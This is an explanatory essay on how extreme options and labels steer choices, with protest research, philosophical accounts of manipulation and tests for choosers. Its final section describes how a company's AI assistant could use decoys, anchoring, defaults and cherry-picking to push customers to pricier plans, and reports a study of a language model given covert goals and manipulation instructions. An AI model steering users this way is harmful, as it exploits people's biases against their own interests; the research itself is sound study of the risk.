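Readers also saw the radical aims as less extreme than the radical methods. In the climate experiment, changing the methods raised the first group's radicalness score by 46 points, while changing the aims raised it by only 26. If contrast is proportional to the distance between the groups, the aims should have added about 2 points of support, since the methods added 4. The actual gain was about half a point, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points either way, so an effect of the expected size could easily have gone undetected.

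The treasurer's petitioners have an extreme aim but polite methods, so reprinting their petition is harmless if only methods matter. But shoppers in the camera and battery experiments reacted to extreme options that had no methods. One possible reason for the difference is that the shoppers had to choose between options, which forces a comparison, while Simpson and colleagues asked people to rate each group separately. A vote on the budget is more like the shoppers' task.

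A larger experiment found no positive effect from extreme protest methods. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a preprint, reports a nationally representative survey of 8,001 French people. They read about a peaceful march, an occupied office building, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax, and the more extreme the protest, the larger the drop. Support for a more moderate climate group did not rise.

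Chance is unlikely to explain this. With 8,001 people in five groups of about equal size, a gain as large as the one Simpson and colleagues found would have been around four times the standard error. Something about the French public, the protests or the way people learned about the moderates must have been different, or the original effect was smaller than it looked.

Extreme protests don't consistently damage the wider cause either. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) covers two studies by Nylund and his colleagues, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Participants read about either a peaceful rally or activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. The extreme protests put people off the activists, but Nylund found no evidence that they reduced support for the climate movement or for climate action. Simpson and colleagues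 also found no such damage in their experiments.

### Protests people had heard of

People encounter an invented group only once, whereas real groups have been in the news for years. Just Stop Oil, which wanted the British government to stop licensing new oil and gas projects, was constantly in the news. In November 2022 its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week by climbing onto the gantries above it.

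Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest, surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after protests by Just Stop Oil (Ostarek et al., 2024). Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil had grown most also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth and to identify with it more.

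Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil can't explain the whole rise in support for Friends of the Earth. Awareness rose by an average of 0.21 points on the survey's scale, and each extra point was associated with 0.09 points more support. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, a third of the 0.06-point rise in support.

Even that third may have another cause, because the United Nations climate conference COP27 opened in the same week. Anyone who started following news of the conference would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the case for Friends of the Earth. Social Change Lab replies that awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with support for Friends of the Earth but not with support for climate policies, which news of the conference should also have raised. This is a fair point, but it doesn't replace a comparison group. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just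 Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concludes that surveys around real events support the positive flank effect only "to a very small extent".

Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) followed the public for longer, in Germany. Their paper, *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, covers 2,376 news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They used a language model, checked against human readers, to judge how favourable each was to Fridays for Future, the moderate school-strike movement. They then looked at how favourability changed after a burst of coverage of Last Generation, a group known for blocking roads. To allow for other changes in opinion, they compared this with the effect of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

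In the 30 days after more coverage of Last Generation, articles were more favourable to Fridays for Future than that comparison predicted, as were comments at left-leaning outlets, but comments at right-leaning outlets were less favourable. None of these patterns lasted, and the only long-term effect found was a negative one in comments at left-leaning outlets. Commenters are hardly typical of the public, but the split suggests how readers moving in opposite directions could produce an average near zero.

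A separate German study, *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience*, found that concern about climate change rose by about 1.0 percentage point after peaceful protests and 1.6 points after confrontational ones. The difference between the two rises wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that confrontation doesn't put people off the whole issue, though concern isn't the same as support for a group or a policy.

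| Source | Support for the moderate neighbour | Support for the wider cause |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Small rise | No change |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | No rise | Fell |
| Social Change Lab | Small rise, cause uncertain | No clear link with awareness of the radicals |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | Brief rise in articles and left-leaning comments, brief fall in right-leaning comments | – |
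| Anthropocene Magazine | – | No evidence of a fall |
| *Increase in concerns about climate change following climate strikes and civil disobedience* | – | Concern rose |

### The Overton window

Activists often defend extreme demands by appealing to the Overton window, the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. The name comes from Joseph Overton, an American policy analyst. They argue that an extreme proposal widens the range, so that a policy just outside it becomes respectable. On this view, the petitioners help the librarian even if nobody votes for them, because Sunday opening will seem ordinary in a few years.

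Social Change Lab mentions that activists call making moderates more palatable by comparison "shifting the window". But shifting the window is a much bigger change than a flank effect, which can consist of a person rating one group a few points higher minutes after reading about another. The window moves only if the public accepts *policies* it used to reject, and goes on accepting them.

The closest test of an extreme proposal is the part of the climate experiment that varied the first group's aim. Some participants read that the group wanted to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and others read that it wanted to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. Those who read about the one-year aim rated the second group's agenda about 21 out of 100 for radicalness, and the others rated it about 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The studies of radical methods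 don't back the claim either, because support for climate policies stayed the same in the climate experiment and fell in France.

None of this refutes the claim, since reading an argument once is different from hearing it for ten years. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to follow similar towns for years, some with a loud campaign for an extreme budget and some without. Historical cases are a poor substitute because the first supporters of a fringe idea that became normal can look like the cause when they may only have been early, and people forget the fringe ideas that never caught on.

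The best-known historical case is donations to American civil rights organisations in the 1960s. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term "radical flank effect", studied them in 1984. According to Social Change Lab's summary, he found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations such as the NAACP as more radical ones emerged, with Martin Luther King's organisation counted among the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn, however, that causation can run the other way in such cases, because a group may turn radical when it sees a moderate rival getting the attention.

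### Contrast or guilt by association

Contrast and association can affect the same person at once. In the climate experiment, radical methods led people to think that the public supported the moderate group, and people who thought this tended to support the group themselves. When Simpson and colleagues controlled for perceived public support, the remaining effect of the radical methods on support was negative. The small overall gain may therefore be the difference between two larger, opposing effects, and a slight change of circumstances could reverse it.

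Whether people see one group or two probably matters most. In the golf club experiment, the "extremists" led the very proposal that students were judging, so there was no moderate neighbour to benefit and the label could only do harm. Simpson and colleagues described two organisations with different names and methods. They expect the benefit to the moderates to shrink or reverse if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are one, and to grow if the moderates publicly distance themselves from the other group. This is plausible, but their experiments didn't vary how separate the two groups appeared.

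Berglund and colleagues describe how the British government and right-leaning newspapers tried to connect Just Stop Oil with the Labour Party. The Daily Mail, which wrote the most about Just Stop Oil, used the word "eco-zealots" in 792 of the 2,506 articles that mentioned the group. Even so, Berglund and colleagues found that Just Stop Oil had not turned the public against Britain's policy of cutting net carbon emissions to zero, though they considered its effect on support for the climate movement more ambiguous.

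The effect may also depend on when people hear about each group. People who read about both within minutes will almost inevitably compare them. Simpson and colleagues admit that this favours contrast, and that people who hear about the moderates weeks later may remember only that activists of that sort throw bottles. Social Change Lab's survey has the same weakness, because it asked about both organisations together. The German coverage is consistent with contrast being brief, but it doesn't show that association then replaces it.

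Studies conflict on whether the effect depends on the audience's politics. Right-leaning German commenters moved against the moderates, and Social Change Lab found hints that people already cool towards Friends of the Earth became less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about Just Stop Oil. Yet Simpson and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents, and found that the benefit to the moderates didn't depend on party. Perhaps hostile readers associate moderate groups with the radicals only when they already dislike those groups, and Simpson's participants had no prior opinion of the moderate organisation because it was invented for the experiment.

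The best-supported finding is that extreme methods hurt the people who use them. They may help their moderate neighbours, but the effect is small where it appears at all, and the largest experiment didn't find it. There is stronger evidence that an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the one next to it, though most of it comes from studies of shopping.

This means the petition won't help the treasurer much unless she can convince residents that the head librarian is behind it. He can make that harder by opposing the petition, in the same leaflet if she lets him, and saying that he wants only Sundays.

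## When the tactic is manipulation, and how to test for it

Suppose everything in the treasurer's leaflet is true, and the town could adopt any of the budgets it lists. If she has still done something wrong, the wrong must be in how she gets residents to reason about the budgets.

### The argument from extremity

She hopes that a resident will reason like this:

1. The $2.4 million budget is at the end of the range.
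2. Options at the end of a range are usually worse than options nearer the middle.
3. So the town should probably avoid the $2.4 million budget.

This isn't a silly argument. It is a decent rule of thumb whenever both premises are true.

The $2.4 million budget is at the top of the leaflet's range only because the treasurer added a $1.6 million option. It may not be at the top of a range she didn't choose. If 40 towns of the same size spend between $1.9 million and $3.5 million on their libraries, $2.4 million is in the lower half of that range.

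Options at the ends of a list are usually worse only under two conditions. First, it must be possible to have too much or too little of something, as with the thickness of a coat. If more is always better, or less is, the best option is at one end, as with surgeons' death rates, where the lowest is best. Second, whoever drew up the list must have tried to centre it on what suits the people choosing, as the information account of extremeness aversion assumes.

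A resident should draw different conclusions from the same list of budgets depending on who drew it up. Suppose she thinks $2.0 million and $2.4 million are equally likely to be the better budget. An honest clerk adds a third budget so that the one he thinks is better falls in the middle, and he judges correctly three times out of four. If he adds $1.6 million, she should now think there is a 75% chance that $2.0 million is better. If the treasurer wrote the leaflet, the chance should stay at 50%, because the treasurer would add $1.6 million whichever budget was better.

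If the resident doesn't know who wrote it, and thinks the clerk and the treasurer equally likely, she needs two figures. The chance of seeing $1.6 million on the list is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.875 if $2.0 million is better, and 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 if $2.4 million is better. The chance that $2.0 million is better is then

0.875 / (0.875 + 0.625) ≈ 58%.

So she should lean towards $2.0 million only slightly. The treasurer gains most if residents mistake her for the clerk.

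The argument also seems stronger than it is because "extreme" can mean "last on the list" or "far from what is right". Anyone who infers the second from the first has assumed what the treasurer needed to prove.

### The fallacy of the middle

People make the reverse mistake when they conclude that an option is right because it is in the middle. The treasurer's list has $2.0 million in the middle and the head librarian's has $2.4 million, so a resident who trusts the middle option would have to believe that each budget is better than the other.

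Sometimes the middle option is the worst one. If a library's roof leaks, for example, the town can leave it alone, mend half of it or mend all of it. Mending half costs money and still lets the rain in.

The middle option deserves some trust when the options are independent estimates of the same thing. If three surveyors value a house without consulting each other, the middle valuation is a sensible guess, because each is as likely to be too high as too low. But three numbers from one surveyor are only one opinion, however far apart they are.

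It would also be a mistake to reject the $2.0 million budget because the treasurer used a trick to promote it. Her trick is a reason to ignore where the budget falls among the options, but its price and opening hours may well make it the better deal.

### What counts as manipulation

Most writers on manipulation agree that it is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but they disagree about what it is. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) reviews the main proposals. (Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, defends one of them, so its objections to the others come from a competitor.)

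One proposal is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal messages, if they worked as people imagine, but not guilt trips or flattery, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has still thought about what to do. A looser version, which counts any influence that isn't a reason, covers too much. Dressing smartly for a job interview gives the employer almost no evidence about how the applicant will look on an ordinary workday, but few people would call it manipulative.

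Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to give people faulty mental states. On this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice, and a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. This fits tricks well but nagging badly, since a parent who buys a phone to stop the nagging may have no false beliefs. In 2025 Noggle widened the account to cover mistakes in general, including giving in against one's better judgement. It is still disputed whether people who yield to pressure are making that mistake.

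*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) defines manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". On this account, the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. Nagging is a problem for this account too, because the target notices it.

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes that a statement or action is manipulative if it does not "sufficiently" engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate before they choose. Because of the word "sufficiently", this test doesn't have to count a smart suit or a catchy slogan as manipulation, but people can still disagree about how much reflection is enough.

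Posner treats manipulation as an indirect form of fraud in *The Law, Economics, and Psychology of Manipulation*, a reply to Sunstein. The manipulator sees that someone has made a wrong assumption and doesn't correct it, or takes advantage of people's tendency to draw wrong conclusions. The treasurer fits this description closely, because she tells residents nothing false but expects them to infer something false from the list.

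### Four cases

These accounts agree about some uses of extremeness and disagree about others. Consider four people.

An auditor warns residents that the petitioners' $2.8 million would be more than any of the 40 similar towns spends on its library, and in this case the warning is accurate. A shopkeeper who sells cameras at $170 and $240 adds one at $470 that she doesn't expect to sell. An adviser gives the mayor three options, two of them absurd, which is what Kissinger accused government departments of doing. A campaigner calls Sunday opening radical because he believes it is.

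The verdicts in the table are inferences from the definitions, not rulings by the people who proposed them.

| Case | Influence without reasons | Faulty mental state | Hidden influence | Too little reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor's accurate warning | No | No, if the alarm suits the risk | No | No |
| Shopkeeper's $470 camera | Yes | Depends on what she is trying to make people think | Usually | Probably |
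| Adviser's padded list | Yes | Yes | Until the mayor notices | Yes |
| Campaigner's sincere "radical" | Partly | Depends on whose standard applies | No | Depends on what else he says |

The auditor gives residents a relevant fact about a range he didn't invent. But he could still mislead them with true figures, for example by comparing the town with 200 others and reporting only the 40 that made $2.8 million look high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same worry about purely informative advertising, which can mislead through its choice of information.

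Whether the shopkeeper is manipulating her customers depends a lot on what she is trying to do. If she wants them to believe that $240 is a normal price for a camera, and she knows it isn't, she is trying to give them a false belief. But if she sincerely thinks that most people regret buying the $170 camera, she wants customers to reach what she considers the right conclusion, and it is less clear that she is trying to make them fall short of any ideal.

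On Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone can manipulate you into doing what you have good reason to do if he gets you to do it for the wrong reason. On this view the honest shopkeeper still manipulates her customers, because the existence of a more expensive camera is no reason to buy the $240 one.

A third shopkeeper might copy the display from a trade magazine and never wonder why it works. Michael Klenk would still count her as a manipulator, because he thinks a manipulator is someone who doesn't care whether her method shows people good reasons, even if she has no plan to deceive anyone. Accounts that require an intention to mislead would excuse both her and Williams-Sonoma, which apparently didn't foresee that its $429 bread machine might help to sell the $275 one. That excuse wouldn't apply to a shop that noticed the extra sales and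 kept the expensive machine on the shelf to produce them.

The adviser's conduct is the hardest to defend. A mayor relies on him to judge which options deserve attention, and he lists two that he knows do not. The only real disagreement is over a mayor who sees through the tactic, as Obama's advisers did with Riedel's list. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so on their account it is hard to call this manipulation, even if the mayor still moves towards the middle option. Noggle (1996) would still call it manipulation, because he defines manipulation as an attempt, whether or not it succeeds.

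The accounts disagree most about the campaigner. In 1996, Noggle judged manipulators by their own standards, so a campaigner who believes that alarm is appropriate isn't manipulating residents by trying to alarm them. Jason Hanna and others use an objective standard, so if Sunday opening is an ordinary idea, the campaigner manipulates residents without knowing it. Both standards have awkward results, since a fanatic can hardly manipulate anyone on the subject of his fanaticism under Noggle's, and an honest mistake about library policy becomes a kind of manipulation under the objective one.

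Sunstein's test depends on what the campaigner gives people to think about, rather than on whether he is sincere. Residents have nothing to reflect on if he only calls Sunday opening "radical", but if he explains that no town in the county has tried it and that it would raise the library's budget by a fifth, they can check both claims and decide whether they matter. This distinction seems the most useful one for a reader who can't tell whether he is sincere.

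Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is a matter of degree, with no sharp boundary. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature that people object to and asking whether it is a problem. With this tactic, the feature is that the presenter includes an option or picks a word to influence the choice rather than to inform the chooser.

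Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity*, Sunstein separates what manipulation is, what is wrong with it and when it might be justified. A hospital canteen could drop its largest fizzy drink so that the next size down looked extreme, and its customers might be healthier for it. Sunstein's 2016 article gives two reasons to object anyway: manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy and dignity, and it may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own.

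*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that manipulation reduces autonomy needs evidence. The canteen's customers, for example, can still buy two small drinks. But the treasurer has less excuse than the canteen, because she is paid to inform residents about the budget and is steering them towards the budget she wants.

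### Every list has to end somewhere

The treasurer might reply that she had no choice, because any list has a top and a bottom, and something has to be in the middle. If she had listed only two budgets, both would have been at an end. Defenders of nudges, which steer people without forcing them by making small changes to how a choice is presented, have used a similar argument. A doctor must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and if she gives both, one has to come first.

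The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with an example. Jones is on his way to a job interview on an underground train so crowded that he can't avoid bumping into people. He notices a rival for the same job and bumps him out of the door just as it closes. Someone was bound to bump the rival, but that doesn't excuse Jones for doing it on purpose.

Any list the treasurer presents will have some effect on residents, but she doesn't have to choose it for that effect. One test is whether she would still include the $1.6 million budget if she knew it wouldn't influence the choice between the other two. She would if some residents want it or the council might have to fall back on it. If she wouldn't, she included it to steer people.

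This doesn't always give a clear answer. She may have both motives, and may not know which one decided her choice. If two lists are equally defensible, she can reduce her influence by letting someone else pick, or by following a rule she adopted before she knew which budget it would favour, such as listing every proposal with 100 signatures. She can also extend the range in both directions. In the earlier toy calculation, where disadvantages count double, a list of four evenly spaced budgets from $1.6 million to $2.8 million gives $2.0 million and $2.4 million the same score (−4) and each end a worse one (−6), so it favours neither of the budgets the town is arguing about.

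### Tests for a chooser

A resident can't read the treasurer's mind, but she can find out whether the list is affecting her own choice.

The most thorough test is to judge each budget alone, by criteria she set before she saw the list. Suppose the town has 10,000 households that share the cost equally, so each $400,000 costs her household $40 a year. She decides that a visit to the library is worth $5 to her family. She then estimates how many more or fewer visits they would make under each budget than they do with the current hours.

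| Budget | Change in cost | Change in visits | Value of those visits | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.6 million | −$40 | −20 | −$100 | −$60 |
| $2.0 million | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| $2.4 million | +$40 | +12 | +$60 | +$20 |
| $2.8 million | +$80 | +16 | +$80 | $0 |

She should vote for $2.4 million. It beats $2.0 million by $20 whichever other budgets the leaflet lists, because no balance in the table depends on them. If the leaflet made her feel that $2.4 million was a bit too high, she now knows that the feeling didn't come from anything she cares about.

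The method doesn't favour the librarian, since a neighbour whose family would visit on only five Sundays would get $25 of value for his $40 and should choose $2.0 million. The result is uncertain because the $5 is a guess. If a visit is worth less than about $3.33 to her, she should choose $2.0 million too. The table also ignores what Sunday opening is worth to other people, which she may want to count. But she is now considering the value of a visit to the library, which is what the decision is about. She should write the $5 down before she reads the leaflet, or she may choose whatever figure justifies the budget she already prefers.

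A quicker test is for her to cover the option she suspects, the $1.6 million budget, and ask herself which of the other two she wants. If she liked $2.0 million a moment ago and now prefers $2.4 million, the treasurer's addition was influencing her. But she can't forget the number she covered, and it may still influence her. Simonson's students reacted to a battery they knew they couldn't have, which is a similar situation. It would be better to ask a friend who hasn't read the leaflet to choose between $2.0 million and $2.4 million.

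A council can do this properly by randomly splitting a sample of residents in half and sending one half a list of two budgets and the other a list of three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the $2.0 million budget's relative share from 50% to 61%, it would need about 320 people in each half who chose one of those two budgets, which is feasible for an ordinary local survey.

She can also add a more expensive option, such as $2.8 million, so that $2.4 million is no longer the highest price on the list. If $2.4 million then looks reasonable, she had been reacting to its position and needs a better way to decide. This doesn't show that $2.4 million is right, since the librarian could have listed $2.8 million to make it look reasonable.

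To test a label, she can replace it with a description, such as rewriting "the radical budget" as "the budget that adds Sunday opening for $400,000 a year", and see whether she still objects. She can also ask the treasurer what "radical" means here. The answer may be a fact, such as that no nearby town opens its library on Sundays, but if the treasurer has no answer, she can ignore the word. Describing the plan in plain terms also works against a straw man, provided she takes the description from the librarian's own proposal and not from the treasurer's speech.

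Finally, she can ask who chose the list and what that person wants, because the honest clerk and the treasurer could have printed identical leaflets. A list is most informative when the person who drew it up had a reason to draw up a different one. For example, if the head librarian, who wants more money, had added the $1.6 million budget himself, the addition would be hard to explain as a trick.

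### Whether the defences work

People do consider who chose the options, but they tend to be more suspicious of a decoy than of an added extreme. Bogard, Reiff and colleagues (2024), in *Social inferences from choice context*, showed 552 Americans a flyer from an invented internet provider. Some saw two plans. Others also saw either a decoy, which was slower and more expensive than one of the plans, or a third plan that was faster and more expensive than both. Distrust of the company, on a scale from 1 to 11, averaged 4.46 with two plans and 6.22 with the decoy. With the faster, more expensive plan it averaged 4.17, so adding a new extreme did not increase distrust.

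This is good news for the treasurer, who is adding a new extreme rather than a decoy, but she should still avoid an absurd one. In another of the experiments, with 797 people, the added plan was only trivially faster than its neighbour but cost far more. Trust averaged 0.24 on a scale from −7 to 7, compared with 1.09 when there were two plans and −1.49 when the added plan was an outright decoy. When the flyer gave an innocent explanation for the decoy, a temporary discount on the better plan, trust averaged 1.04, but a presenter can invent an explanation like that.

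Distrusting the presenter doesn't necessarily protect people's choices either. Bogard and colleagues asked 402 people to imagine shopping for binoculars on Amazon. A decoy made them distrust the seller more, and the share who said they would look at other sellers rose from 74.5% to 83.0%. But the share who said they would choose the favoured pair if they bought from this seller also rose, from 72% to 84%. The residents can't switch to another town council the way these shoppers could switch sellers.

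Knowing about the tactic can even strengthen it. *Why Do People Suggest What They Do Not Want?* (Hamilton, 2003) reports three studies of people who add options to influence someone else's choice. They used these effects systematically, though Hamilton describes no marketing training, and under some conditions the tactic worked better when the other person noticed the attempt. One possible reason is that a shopper who sees which camera the shop is pushing takes it as a recommendation. In the basketball predictions, too, people knew that the limit came from their own phone number, but it still held them back.

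Thinking about what matters before seeing the options looks more promising. Carlson and Bond (2006), in *Improving Preference Assessment*, asked 175 students to choose a hotel for a beach holiday. Half first wrote down what they might care about in a hotel's location, pool and services. Adding a decoy raised the favoured hotel's share from 56.3% to 76.4% among students who hadn't done this, but only from 58.1% to 60.8% among those who had.

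The result is less certain than these figures make it seem. The decoy's effect was about 17 points smaller among students who wrote a list, but that difference has a standard error of about 15 points because each group had only about 42 people. In an earlier version, students read a ready-made list of features instead of writing one. The decoy again had no effect on those who read the list, but 82.1% of them chose the favoured hotel even without a decoy, compared with 55.2% of those who didn't read it. That left the decoy little room to raise the share, and suggests that the list itself may have steered people.

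However, the pattern held across four studies, including one that influenced choices by changing the wording of a question. Students chose between bookings at two beach resorts, one average in every respect and the other with both very good and very bad features. When Carlson and Bond asked which booking to keep, 64.2% preferred the average resort, compared with 44.1% when they asked which to cancel. Among students who had read about the possible features beforehand, the figures were 63.6% and 60.4%.

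None of the four studies tested the compromise effect, and the method may not remove it. Simonson and Tversky's students had also seen the range of cameras in advance, and they still favoured the middle one. Perhaps people have to decide what each feature is worth, as the resident did with her $5, and not just look at the features. Carlson and Bond didn't test judging each option alone, because their students also saw the hotels side by side. Someone who judges options one at a time can't be swayed by a range she hasn't seen, but she may not know whether 16 functions is a lot for a calculator. She needs some comparison, preferably one the presenter didn't supply.

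The largest experiments on defences concern false dilemmas. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made five videos of about a minute and a half, each on a different manipulation technique, including false dilemmas, which they call false dichotomies. Each video warns viewers that someone may try to mislead them, explains the technique and shows a harmless, funny example. The researchers call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened dose of a disease.

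Americans watched one of these videos or an unrelated one, then rated ten invented social media posts, some of which used the technique. The researchers scored how well people told the misleading posts from the neutral ones, so distrusting every post would not raise a person's score. Of the five videos, the one on false dichotomies had the largest effect on recognising the technique, at 0.68 standard deviations. This means a random viewer of that video would outscore a random viewer of the unrelated one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% if the video had no effect.

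The video's benefit was smaller on measures closer to behaviour. It was 0.32 standard deviations for judging which posts were trustworthy and 0.22 for deciding which to share. A viewer would make better sharing decisions than a non-viewer only about 56% of the time. Participants did not have to choose between policies.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and, within a day, asked some viewers which technique a headline used. One headline claimed that the country had to choose between better education and tackling street crime. The researchers collected 22,632 answers, about half from similar users who hadn't seen the advertisements. The false-dichotomy video improved the rate of correct answers by the equivalent of a rise from 50% to 56–57%. The gain across both videos was smaller, and fell just short of the minimum the researchers had decided in advance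 would matter. Social Science Space's *Prebunking on YouTube in the Fight Against Misinformation* (2022) reports an improvement of 5–10%, at a cost of less than 4p per view.

Even that gain may overstate the video's effect. Each headline used the technique from the matching advertisement, so a viewer could answer correctly just by naming the technique he had heard about the day before. The earlier studies were a fairer test because some of their posts were not manipulative.

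Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) later tested how long the protection lasts in five experiments with 11,759 people, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Videos and written messages could still have an effect after a month, while the effect of games seemed to fade faster. Reminders that refreshed people's memory of the lesson helped the protection last longer. According to Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, some people in the video experiment got a reminder after ten days that either repeated the video, went over how to spot manipulation or renewed the warning. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, have since added six videos on other manipulation tactics and logical fallacies.

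A resident who had watched a video about false dilemmas might well object when the treasurer says the town must choose between $2.0 million and a library that never closes. The video could have taught her to recognise that kind of claim as false. It would help her less with the leaflet, because a list with a $1.6 million budget at the bottom contains no claim for her to reject.

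## Manipulation by AI systems, and of them

The treasurer's leaflet gives every resident the same list, so the head librarian can read it and object. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT can write a different list for each person who asks, and usually nobody else sees it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) mentions money, job searches, medical care and legal problems among the things people now ask about. Some companies also let assistants shop for customers, and the assistant then has to choose from a list that someone else arranged.

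### One question, three lists

Suppose a customer who uses about 8 gigabytes of data a month asks the assistant on a phone company's website which plan to get. The assistant replies that there is a 10-gigabyte plan for $20 and a 40-gigabyte plan for $35. She will probably see that the 10-gigabyte plan covers her and take it.

Suppose a company sells 10 GB of data for $20 and 40 GB for $35, and earns more from the $35 plan. Its AI assistant could mention a third plan by replying, "We have 10 GB for $20, 40 GB for $35 and unlimited data for $60." The $20 plan is now the smallest of three and the $35 plan is in the middle, although neither has changed. If the company wanted to sell the $20 plan, the assistant could replace the unlimited plan with a 2 GB one for $12, which would make $35 the highest price in the reply. Both replies would be accurate, since all four plans exist at the prices given.

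The treasurer did the same thing with her $1.6 million budget, but she had to settle on one list. If the customer says that $35 sounds like a lot, the assistant can try again by comparing it with a $75 family plan.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) sorts the ways AI systems that write text can persuade people into six groups. One group, "alteration of choice environment", contains five techniques, and the phone company's assistant could use any of them.

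| Technique | What the assistant could do |
|---|---|
| Anchoring | Mention the $60 plan first, so that $35 sounds low |
| Default | Say it will sign her up for the $35 plan unless she objects |
| Decoy | Add a 30-gigabyte plan that also costs $35 |
| Reference-point framing | Say that she would lose 30 gigabytes by taking the $20 plan |
| Cherry-picking | Leave out that the $20 plan includes free calls abroad |

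The list doesn't include the compromise effect by name, but El-Sayed and colleagues describe decoys loosely. Their example is a recommendation far from what the user wants, which changes how good the other suggestions look. The unlimited plan fits that description, even though it isn't inferior to any of the other options.

El-Sayed and colleagues also ranked the six groups by how likely each is to harm people's reasoning. Deception came first. Altering the choice environment came fifth, ahead of only personalisation, partly because any useful reply has to arrange information somehow, and only some arrangements hide or distract from what matters. They say the ranking is "not an exact science" and used it to decide which safeguards to develop first.

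Their definition of manipulation suits software better than most of the philosophers' definitions because it doesn't depend on what the system intended. A reply is manipulative under this definition if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in a way likely to damage her decision-making. The reply with the unlimited plan probably exploits a bias, but whether it damages the customer's decision depends partly on whether she would have wanted to hear about unlimited data anyway.

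### Presentation still matters in a chat

Most experiments on how presentation affects choice used questionnaires, and the effects might differ in a conversation. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) tested 1,648 people on decisions from classic experiments, presented by a chatbot. In one, the chatbot gave the distance to a restaurant in either miles or minutes. In others, it described one option as the current arrangement. The wording affected people's choices, and people tended to stick with what they already had.

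Before the decision, some participants answered easy questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare musicians whom the chatbot described only relative to each other. For example, it gave the fourth musician's fee relative to the third's, and the third's relative to the first's. Participants found the comparison more demanding, and it made the biases stronger in some of the tasks.

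Pilli and Nallur didn't test the compromise effect. It would be risky to assume that a tiring conversation strengthens it too, because earlier research found the effect was stronger when people had plenty of time.

Pilli and Nallur also asked language models, the programs behind AI assistants, to predict what each participant would choose. The results were mixed, but in several cases the predictions were more accurate when the model was given the participant's earlier conversation. Pilli and Nallur hope that assistants will use such predictions to help people decide more carefully. A phone company could use the same predictions to identify which customers would take the middle plan.

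### An assistant with a covert goal

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested how well an assistant can change people's minds when they don't know its goal. They ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Some considered a public policy, some divided an imaginary sum between a steady investment fund and a risky one, and others chose between two food supplements, one more effective and the other with fewer side effects. All the participants then learned more about their subject in one of three ways and gave their opinion again.

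One group chatted with a model that had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. A second group chatted with a model that had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and the researchers told this model not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The third group read cards that also favoured one side. The experiments therefore compare one-sided chats with one-sided reading, and don't measure how far either moved people compared with balanced information.

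The table gives the percentage who changed sides, among people who started out on the opposite side from the model or the cards. (The percentages come from the published counts.)

| Subject | Cards | Chat, covert goal only | Chat, instructions to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, both kinds of chat changed significantly more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two chats. In health, only the chat with instructions to manipulate beat the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards were unusually persuasive because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found the chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, perhaps because the model's safeguards made it cautious.

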